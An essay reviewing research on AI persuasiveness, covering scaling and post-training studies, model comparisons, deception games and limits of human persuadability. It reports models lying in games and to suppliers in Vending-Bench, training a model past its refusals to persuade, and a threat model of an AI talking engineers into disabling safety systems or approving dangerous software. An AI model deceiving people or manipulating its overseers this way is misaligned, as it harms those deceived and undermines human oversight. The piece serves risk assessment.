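In the Levers study, 76,977 participants in the UK each discussed political issues with one of a wide range of models. To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers trained open models, which anyone can download and retrain, on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Companies' own chatbots also differ in their post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from raw text. The researchers measured scale by compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training.

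Across all the models, ten times as much compute added an estimated 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The estimate was 1.83 points among models with identical post-training, but only 0.32 points among the companies' own models, with an interval from -1.2 to 1.9.

Scale therefore does seem to make models more persuasive, but slowly. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, adding 10 points through scale alone would take about two million times as much compute. Some other changes helped more than a tenfold increase in compute:

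| Change | Estimated gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the compute | 3.19 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Telling the model to persuade with information | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (companies' models) | 0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

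The two versions of GPT-4o date from August 2024 and March 2025, and the researchers assumed they were the same size. At the estimated rate, gaining the 3.5 points that separate them would take about 160 times as much compute. The newer version also had a larger effect (11.8 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), both of which probably took far more compute to train.

Post-training can also make a model more intelligent, and companies use it to improve reasoning and mathematics, so this does not mean that post-training matters more than intelligence. OpenAI's methods are secret, so the 3.5 points could have come from better reasoning, a more engaging manner or a tendency to include more facts.

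Some evidence supports the last explanation. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and its lead over the older version was largest under that instruction. But its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Among the uniformly trained models, by contrast, larger ones were more accurate as well as more persuasive.

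### Training a model to persuade

The Levers study used a reward model to put into practice the idea of persuasion as prediction plus search. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how people's attitudes changed, teaching it to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. At every turn, this reward model chose the highest-rated of the persuading model's draft replies.

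With this help, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could therefore build very persuasive systems. But the model that picked Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the result did not come from the small model alone.

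Extra facts probably explain only a small part of the gain. With the reward model, the open models made about 1.2 more claims per conversation. Across the different instructions tested, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the added claims would account for less than 0.4 points of the 2.3-point gain. The rest may have come from more relevant claims or better wording, which suggests that a model can become more persuasive without making many more claims.

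The companies' own models gained less, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike, so the reward model had less variety to choose from. The method also chose only among replies written under the same instructions. A system that could switch strategies, for example from citing statistics to telling a story, might have gained more.

The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive conditions would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.5 points. About 30% of the claims in these conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims may have been a by-product rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

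Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got different results from training by imitation. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments for the same claim. Each of the 835 participants read texts on ten issues from one of these versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

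The version trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-trained version. The pairs of arguments added only 0.03, but with about 167 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

Imitation may have helped here because a model that has just been trained on text from conspiracy websites is easy to improve on. The models in the Levers study, by contrast, could already hold an ordinary conversation before they learned to imitate successful ones. GPT-4 also did no better than neutral text in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, although it had been persuasive in much larger experiments, so it is risky to generalise from their results.

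### Comparing the leading models

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of companies' models. They ran one experiment in August 2025 and another in November, after several companies had released new models. Some participants discussed whether to raise the federal minimum wage, and others discussed tuition fees for illegal immigrants. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side:

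| Company | August model | Immigration | Minimum wage | November model | Both issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |

Claude came first in both experiments, and Grok came last except on the minimum wage in August. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive of the six models they tested against human experts.

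This ranking does not follow general capability very closely. Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. Analysts described Gemini 3 as the biggest advance in general intelligence in more than half a year, yet it was no more persuasive than GPT-5. Refusals cannot explain the differences, because the models almost always agreed to argue their assigned side.

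The ranking also depends on the instructions. In November, telling the models to use information, instead of simply to persuade, cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3. If each model gets the instruction that suits it better, Claude's lead over GPT-5 disappears. A company could therefore underestimate how persuasive its model is by testing it with the wrong instructions.

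GPT-5 with the simple instruction stood out for urging people to act, such as by signing a petition. Conversations with more of these appeals moved people further, while those that relied more on named sources and numbers did not. But a model may wait until someone is starting to agree before suggesting a petition, so the appeals could be a result of successful persuasion as much as a cause.

Newer models may be more persuasive than older ones from the same company. Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline. Claude's lead over Grok grew from an average of 3.4 points across the two issues in August to 6.9 points in November. GPT went from slightly behind Grok to 3.8 points ahead, and Gemini's lead grew from about 1.8 points to 2.9.

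These comparisons are shaky, because an unusually bad result for Grok in November would make all three rivals appear to have improved. In November, unlike in August, the chatbots always argued against the listener's existing view. Google's entry also changed from a small, fast model to its most capable one.

Comparisons with campaign advertisements also suggest that newer models are more persuasive. In an earlier experiment, the same group found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and advertisements. In the August 2025 experiment, all four models beat the immigration video described earlier. On the minimum wage, they averaged 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from the earlier experiment. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness. They may be right, but the models also differ in how their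 makers trained them to talk, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of this training from that of general capability.

A model's skill at persuasion is also different from how readily it complies with requests to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Someone recruiting for a violent group might therefore get more help from Gemini than from Claude, even though Claude was more persuasive on ordinary political issues.

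### Models that persuade other models

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models as the listeners. In the thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) says that human sceptics would be ideal but that limited time and resources ruled them out. Roy measures persuasion by how far a listener's beliefs move, regardless of direction, so an argument that backfired could score as well as one that worked.

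General capability seems to matter much more in these tests. Cheng and You had models try to persuade Llama 3.1 8B of a claim over three rounds, after which Llama rated its support on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, raised the rating by 1.27 points on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04 and GPT-4o by 0.62. Most small models raised it by 0.2 to 0.4. The stronger models also varied their messages more between rounds, which may mean that they were adapting to the listener or that they had more arguments to draw on.

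The persuader that Cheng and You trained by reinforcement learning was a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. It received a reward whenever the simulated listener moved towards its side, which made similar messages more likely in future. The training nearly doubled its effect on Llama 3.1 8B. But the listener could matter more than the persuader:

| Persuader | Listener: Llama 3.1 8B | Listener: Mistral 7B |
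|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 0.21 | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B after training | 0.38 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 1.81 |

DeepSeek-R1 was more than three times as persuasive as the trained small model when Llama was the listener, but only about 8% more persuasive when Mistral was. Even before training, the small model persuaded Mistral more than DeepSeek-R1 persuaded Llama. The apparent benefit of intelligence varied so much between these two simulated listeners that neither is a reliable guide to its benefit in persuading people.

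Unlike a human listener, a model reads every word, has no job or friends to consider, and learned from much the same text as the persuader. It may therefore accept arguments that would bore a person, or miss a tone that would put a person off. Cheng and You cite earlier work by Anthropic in which the persuasiveness scores models gave did not match human judgements well.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous abilities it assesses. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm.

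Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a test in which a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran an influence campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. In July, Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 5 well below the level needed to run an influence operation by itself.

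This could mean that the ability improved quickly over the summer of 2026. But Anthropic called the September result inconclusive, because the campaign's targets were simulated and models already score so highly on the test that it barely distinguishes between them. Running a campaign also involves planning, creating accounts and scheduling posts, so a model that was excellent at these tasks could score well without being any better at changing a person's mind.

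### Games of alliance and deception

Games measure skill more objectively than opinion ratings do, because someone wins. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, played 40 games against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

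Cicero was a specialized system rather than a general-purpose model. One part predicted what the other players would do and worked out good moves, and a fairly small language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. Meta tried to keep Cicero mostly honest by basing its messages on moves it planned to make, though Cicero could change its plan later.

Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people to find out why it won (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). They concluded that Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy, but that its persuasion and deception remained limited. A player with a good plan may not need to be very persuasive, because it can offer an alliance that benefits the other side.

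Hidden-role games depend more on lying. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill a villager each night, and every day the whole group argues about whom to vote out. The company Foaster.ai held a Werewolf tournament for seven models in 2025. GPT-5 won nearly all of its games and finished far ahead of the other models.

Werewolf requires a model to hide its identity when it plays a werewolf and to spot liars when it plays a villager. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested 18 models in a similar game and found that models trained by reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If this pattern holds more widely, the training that makes models better at reasoning may also make them better liars, without making them equally good at resisting lies.

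In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business and buys its stock from suppliers by email. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and instructed it to do whatever it took to make money. The model earned more than any earlier model. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and promised a refund that it never paid. The lies may have contributed little to its profits, which also depend on choosing the right products and prices.

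More thinking does not always help in the Vending-Bench simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best at its high effort setting, not at the maximum.

Stronger models therefore seem to win more in strategic games, and some lie when it helps them reach their goal. But players in a game know what everyone is trying to achieve, which gives a good planner a large advantage. In the policy game, o3 could not reliably persuade the program without that information. A real negotiator often has to find out whether a supplier is desperate for cash or would rather lose the order than cut the price. Opponents in Werewolf also remember nothing after the game ends, whereas a supplier who catches a buyer lying may refuse to deal with them again.

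### Persuasion compared with mathematics

According to Chen and colleagues, the best models' accuracy on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025. The experiments on political conversation suggest that persuasive effects grew by only a few percentage points over roughly the same period.

The two figures use different scales, so we can't say that mathematics improved ten times as fast. Designers of new mathematics tests choose problems that current models cannot solve, so scores start low. Persuasion experiments started with models already about as persuasive as ordinary people. A correct proof also settles a problem, but an excellent case for a new tax may not persuade someone who cares more about what it would cost them.

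Models became vastly better at difficult reasoning but only somewhat more persuasive, which is still evidence against the idea that influence over people rises in step with general intelligence. It also fits the argument that natural selection left less room to improve on humans in persuasion than in mathematics. But most of these experiments measured opinions after short chats, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI's effects on people's opinions were unrelated to its effects on their actions. Greater intelligence might help a model more in a long negotiation, where planning matters, than in a ten-minute conversation.

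The results also do not show how persuasive models would be if companies worked as hard on persuasion as they do on mathematics, where feedback is much faster and cheaper.

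## How far people can be persuaded at all

Models have become far more capable without becoming far more persuasive, possibly because people are good at resisting persuasion. If so, a brilliant persuader will have little advantage over a competent one. Psychologists have a theory of how people resist, and political scientists have measured how rarely campaigns overcome that resistance. But some conversations, including several with AI, have changed people's minds on subjects where they are usually very hard to persuade.

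### Why gullibility would not have lasted

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from a conflict of interest: listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, and a false statement may do that better than a true one. As with the monkeys' alarm calls, listeners who were misled too often would do better to stop listening. Since people still rely heavily on what others say, Sperber and colleagues infer that the ability to filter out bad information evolved alongside the ability to communicate.

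This argument only shows that listening must have benefited people on average. They could still believe a fair amount of nonsense, as long as the benefit of the useful information outweighed the harm. Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, made a stronger case in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, arguing that people are hard to fool and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail.

Epistemic vigilance includes checking the speaker, the claim and the argument. Listeners judge whether a speaker knows the subject and means well, and their judgment can depend on the situation. You might trust a friend's opinion of Japanese prints, but less so when the friend is selling one. Three-year-olds prefer information from people who have been right before and who seem kind. At about four, children become much choosier about whom they trust and better at manipulating what others believe.

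Listeners check a claim by comparing it with what they already believe. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that Gil is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job. Comparing each claim with everything you know would take too much effort. Sperber and colleagues think people use only the few beliefs that come to mind while they work out what the speaker means.

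Speakers can still give reasons to listeners who don't fully trust them. If Andy doubts Barbara's claim that Steve has a girlfriend, she can point out that Steve keeps visiting New York, and Andy can judge for himself whether the visits support her claim. Sperber and colleagues argue that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate other people's arguments. Their theory therefore allows that people can be persuaded, since someone who rejected every argument would lose much of the benefit of listening.

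The checks also have weak points. People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. Listeners can check the content of a claim only if they know something relevant, which helps explain why people in the policy chats so rarely noticed inaccurate claims.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has argued that people first believe what they hear and check it afterwards, if at all. In one experiment, he and his colleagues showed people made-up facts about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. People distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true.

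Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", people did not accept them automatically. If people are more vigilant when more seems to be at stake, a manipulator might do best with claims that seem unimportant when people hear them.

### What campaigns achieve

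Election campaigns are a good test of these defences because professionals spend large sums trying to change people's minds. Many studies have found that most campaign messages change few minds, and those only briefly. The strongest evidence comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, campaigns in the United States chose whom to contact and what to say.

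For their own experiments, the researchers worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Voters first took an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers later talked to some of them about the candidates and to others about something unrelated, and both groups then took follow-up surveys that did not mention the visit. These are the average effects on support for a candidate or measure:

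| Setting | Effect (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General elections, contact in the last two months (earlier studies) | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General elections, calls and visits in the last two months (including the new studies) | 0.6 | −0.5 to 1.7 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
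| Party primaries | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The best estimate from the earlier studies is that campaign contact late in a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Gains from earlier contact tend to disappear. In late August 2016, Working America's canvassers raised support for the Democratic candidate in Ohio's Senate race by about 6 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. The same approach had no detectable effect when they used it closer to the election.

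Kalla and Broockman think this happens because voters in a general election can rely on party labels and have usually heard both sides by the time they vote. Primaries and ballot measures don't put a party label next to each choice. In a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. So similar persuaders could do very well or achieve nothing, depending on where and when they tried.

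Television advertisements have similarly small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments, with 34,000 people in total, on 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race. Each week, some people saw one or two current campaign advertisements and others saw an advertisement for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement changed ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

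The advertisements also differed little in how well they worked. The estimated standard deviation of their true effects was 0.07 points on the five-point scale, or about 1.8 on the 100-point scale. An advertisement two standard deviations better than average would change ratings by about 5 points out of 100. The earlier example of an AI choosing between messages used a similar σ of 2 points, and even perfect prediction gained only 5 points from a choice of 100 messages.

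Studies of actual votes have found much the same as surveys, which could miss effects that appear only in the voting booth. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with online advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

### Conversations that changed minds

Some of the best evidence against a low limit on persuasion comes from the same researchers who found minimal effects. In deep canvassing, canvassers talk with voters on their doorsteps, listen without judging, tell personal stories and ask voters for theirs. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, where 56 canvassers visited voters to reduce prejudice against transgender people. A comparison group talked about recycling instead. The study followed 501 people who came to the door.

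The conversations lasted about ten minutes and raised people's warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer". By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The conversations' effect was still there three months later. Attack advertisements lowered support for a law protecting transgender people, but their effect soon wore off, and the gap between the two groups remained.

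The result needed confirmation, partly because *Science* had retracted an earlier canvassing study by LaCour and Green in May 2015. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, LaCour denied the accusations against him but could not produce the original data.

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. One experiment, about unauthorised immigrants, compared the full method with the arguments alone, without the stories or non-judgemental listening. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full method improved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, including among Republicans. The share of immigrant-friendly policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

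An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small, equal to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100 if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. But the figure includes everyone who opened the door, even people who soon ended the conversation, and it concerns one of the most divisive subjects in American politics. Deep canvassing shows that a brief conversation can change such attitudes for months, though usually not by much.

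The failure of arguments alone is puzzling, because chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments used arguments to change many people's answers about tuition fees for illegal immigrants. Timing may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues measured one policy opinion straight after the chat, while the canvassing researchers waited at least four days and asked about a range of policies and prejudices. The doorstep conversations without stories also lasted only about five minutes. Stories may change feelings about a group more than arguments do, even if they gave human persuaders no advantage in the policy chats.

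A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand is further evidence that argument can weaken strongly held beliefs. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, so a typical person who began 80% sure would have ended about 64% sure. The drop lasted at least two months.

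Few people know enough to answer every argument that believers in conspiracy theories might raise about the moon landings or the Kennedy assassination. A model trained on a large share of human writing often does, which suggests that some believers seemed impossible to persuade because nobody had answered their actual reasons.

AI conversations have also shifted people's preferences between candidates, which campaigns have very little effect on. In 2025 Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published experiments from the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

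The US effects were larger than those of typical advertisements but still small, which fits Kalla and Broockman's view that voters are hard to move when they have strong party loyalties and know the candidates well. The much larger effects in the other two countries suggest that resistance varies between electorates. However, participants had agreed to the chat and answered questions after it, so these figures are not directly comparable with the effect of a canvasser's visit on a vote weeks later.

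### Arguing less with a machine

Most theories of resistance assume that listeners argue back, at least in their heads. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments suggesting that people do this less with AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to AI argued less and changed their minds more.

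Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people said that a chatbot has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it. This fits Sperber and colleagues' view that people reason largely to convince others. Someone who has given up on convincing the other side may stop looking for counterarguments, including ones that would have kept them from changing their own mind.

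If the effect holds more widely, an AI could sometimes be more persuasive when it is open about being an AI. But when to exercise matters little to most people. A person defending their religion, or an engineer deciding whether to switch off a safety system, has reasons to look for counterarguments even if they can't convince the chatbot. The effect could also shrink if people come to see chatbots as open to argument, as many chatbots already seem to be when users push back.

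### What a small average leaves open

The minimal-effects studies are strong evidence about the messages they tested, but those messages were a narrow sample. People wrote them, mostly for large audiences, and used them in contests where the other side was also campaigning. Each experiment also measured the effect of a little extra persuasion. In 2016, for example, Coppock and colleagues added one or two advertisements to a campaign that had already broadcast hundreds of thousands. We can't infer from the small effect they found what the whole campaign achieved, or what would happen if only one side could speak.

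Kalla and Broockman warn that better methods of persuasion may exist. They point to research on voter turnout, where scholars used psychological theories to get sizeable effects from kinds of contact that had seemed to achieve little. An AI could search for such methods much faster than campaigns do, if it had a way to test them. But campaigns have for decades had strong reasons to look for better methods, so large improvements were probably hard to find with the tools they had.

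An average near zero can also hide a few people who are very easy to persuade. Suppose one voter in 500 would do whatever a message asked and nobody else reacted to it. The average effect would be 0.2 percentage points, well within the range that Kalla and Broockman's figures allow. A campaign would barely notice an effect that small, but a fraudster who contacted a million such voters would have 2,000 victims.

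Experiments have mostly looked for such differences between large groups. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements had similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and on people inside and outside the most contested states. They did not measure personality or interest in politics. In the AI persuasion study by Argyle and colleagues, no kind of message was clearly best for people with a particular starting opinion, but many of the groups had fewer than 100 people. These comparisons make it unlikely that a whole party or region is highly persuadable, but they could easily miss highly persuadable people if only one person in 500 were like that.

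Campaigns can sometimes find more responsive voters by experiment. Working America tested its canvassing early in the 2016 campaign and then concentrated on the kinds of people who had responded. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state. In the full paper, however, they caution that the few successes close to election day could be flukes. They also stress that finding these voters took expensive experiments, because nobody had been able to predict who they would be.

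A persuadable minority would help an AI only if it included people who could do what the AI needed. If one person in 500 were highly susceptible and an AI needed help from any one of ten engineers, the chance that at least one of the ten was susceptible would be about 2%. If any of 1,000 people could help, the chance would be about 86%. But approaching hundreds of people would also give each of them an opportunity to report the AI.

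Cults show that people can come to hold extreme beliefs, but a single message rarely causes this. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses a group of believers who do not welcome dissenters and are wary even of neutral observers, and suggests that such people seem to have moved from ordinary vigilance to "some form of epistemic recklessness". Members of a closed group may be bad at checking speakers and claims, because everyone they trust says the same thing. Experiments with one advertisement or one conversation can't show how far people might be persuaded after months in such a group.

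### Whether persuasion stays tied to good reasons

People who believe in strong epistemic vigilance can accept most of the AI results, because they think listeners who change their minds after hearing relevant facts are behaving sensibly. The psychologist Tom Stafford makes this argument in a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). Stafford argues that the limits of persuasion still depend on "what can reasonably be claimed about reality", since AI persuades by producing more facts. He adds that people can choose whether to be open to persuasion, and might not give a chatbot 14 minutes of their attention if persuasive text were everywhere.

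The election dialogues support part of this reply, since the chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence instead of psychological tricks, though some of those claims were false. In a 2026 follow-up to the conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could weaken it. The model became much worse at strengthening the beliefs when it was told to use only accurate information, so truth limited what it could persuade people of only when it had that instruction.

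People can be persuaded only of claims that seem plausible to them, and a false claim can seem very plausible to someone who has no way to check it. Many claims are still too implausible to work, and no amount of skill would be likely to convince a healthy adult that they have no hands. But on most political questions people can make a reasonable case for either side, so a persuader who is free to choose its facts can push listeners in either direction without saying anything absurd. Similarly, someone trying to get a dangerous piece of software approved would only need a believable reason for approving it today, and would not have to change anyone's view of the world.

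Greater intelligence could let a persuader make more claims plausible. A more capable AI might find real evidence that nobody else had noticed, or invent a story that fits everything the listener knows. Such a story is harder to invent when listeners can consult other people. Sperber and colleagues expect vigilant individuals to develop social safeguards as well as mental ones. For example, a lie that satisfies one engineer may still conflict with a colleague's memory or the company's records.

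## Whether an AI without body, reputation or shared history can earn trust

An engineer may believe a colleague over an AI simply because they have worked together for years. People accept many claims they cannot check because they trust whoever makes them. A newly built AI has no friends, no past and no body, so it would have to win this trust in some other way or do without it.

Someone may like an AI, rely on what it tells them, or take a serious risk on its word, and these don't always go together. You can enjoy talking to a barman while ignoring his stock tips, and follow a satnav without liking it. Lending a friend £5,000 without a contract requires deeper trust, because you lose the money if the friend is dishonest.

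### What deep trust rests on

One basis for trust is a record that others can check. Before hiring a builder, you can ask past customers whether their roofs leak. A new AI model has no record, but it can acquire one much faster than a builder can, because thousands of people can try it on its first day. Until then it benefits from its maker's reputation, although the company's latest model may behave quite differently from the ones that earned that reputation.

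Even a spotless record leaves some doubt. If n similar pieces of advice have all turned out well, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an AI has given good advice every time so far, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of bad advice is about 5.8% after 50 successes and 0.3% after 1,000. This calculation assumes that the next piece of advice resembles the earlier ones, but a con artist may repay several small loans before asking for a large one. If an honest AI and a deceptive one would both have given good advice on small matters, then by Bayes's rule a long record of such advice does not change the probability that the AI is deceptive.

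Repeated dealings encourage honesty because a cheat loses future business. Suppose a shop earns v from each honest sale, the customer has a probability δ of coming back after each one, and cheating would bring in an extra g but drive the customer away for good. Honesty pays if

v × δ / (1 − δ) > g

If a seller makes £10 a sale and the customer has a 90% chance of returning after each one, the future sales are worth £90, so it would be foolish to cheat the customer out of an extra £50. If the chance of returning is 50%, the future sales are worth only £10, and the seller gains by cheating.

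Many chatbots can now remember earlier conversations, so they can deal repeatedly with the same person. But if a chatbot cheats its users, its maker loses customers, while the model may lose nothing that matters to its own goals. The maker may also replace the model within months, and an AI that expected this would have less reason to protect its reputation. Repeated dealings therefore give people more reason to trust the company than the model.

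A costly signal is something that a trustworthy person would do but a fraud would find too great a sacrifice. A friend who sits with you all night in hospital sends one by giving up sleep, but a chatbot gives up nothing by answering at three in the morning, so its kindness is weak evidence of loyalty. Constant availability can still make it seem dependable, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that, according to attachment theory, people become attached to partners they see as safe and reliable. An AI with its own money could send a costly signal by putting down a deposit that the customer keeps if the advice proves bad.

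Shared risk is harder to replace. Climbers on the same rope trust each other partly because a mistake could kill them both. An AI in a data centre does not face that danger, and backup copies would protect it from most other physical dangers. It could share a financial risk if it owned part of a business, and its maker could accept legal liability for its mistakes, but neither would do much to reassure someone whose life depended on the AI.

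Most AI systems lack a physical presence today, though robots could change that. A synthetic voice or face can partly make up for this over a phone or screen. A human intermediary can supply almost everything an AI lacks. A respected manager who passes on an AI's recommendation adds a physical presence, a reputation and a career that will suffer if the advice is wrong, but the AI has to persuade the manager first.

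### Whether an AI label weakens a message

People usually find a reply less empathic if they think an AI wrote it, but an AI label did not make arguments less persuasive in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

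On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 percentage points. The effect was 1.0 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label.

Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result. When the researchers left out everyone who doubted the label they saw, the gap between the AI and the human expert grew to 1.8 points and only just missed statistical significance. Older people also reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

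The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the messages relied on evidence, which can be convincing whoever presents it. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more personal. For example, an AI would struggle to convince readers that a policy had harmed it in childhood if a label identified it as an AI.

Earlier studies found different effects from labelling messages as AI-generated. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label. In another, people thought an AI author less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The difference may come partly from what the researchers measured, since people can rate a source poorly and still believe what it told them.

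Warning people about a chatbot's motives may not protect them much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored product about 61% of the time when a chatbot steered them towards one. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote certain products and marked these as "Sponsored", the figure was still 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the model to hide its intentions reduced its success much more, to 40.7%, perhaps because a hint is weaker than an open recommendation.

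These results matter for the contests between AI and expert persuaders, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell listeners whether their partner was human. A penalty of one or two points for being labeled as AI would have reduced, but not removed, AI's lead over the debaters. However, people might react differently to a label in a 14-minute conversation than on a single message.

### Voices, faces and friends

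In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text but had a clearer advantage in making people believe that an event had really happened. Synthetic video may therefore help an AI more with faking evidence than with arguing a case.

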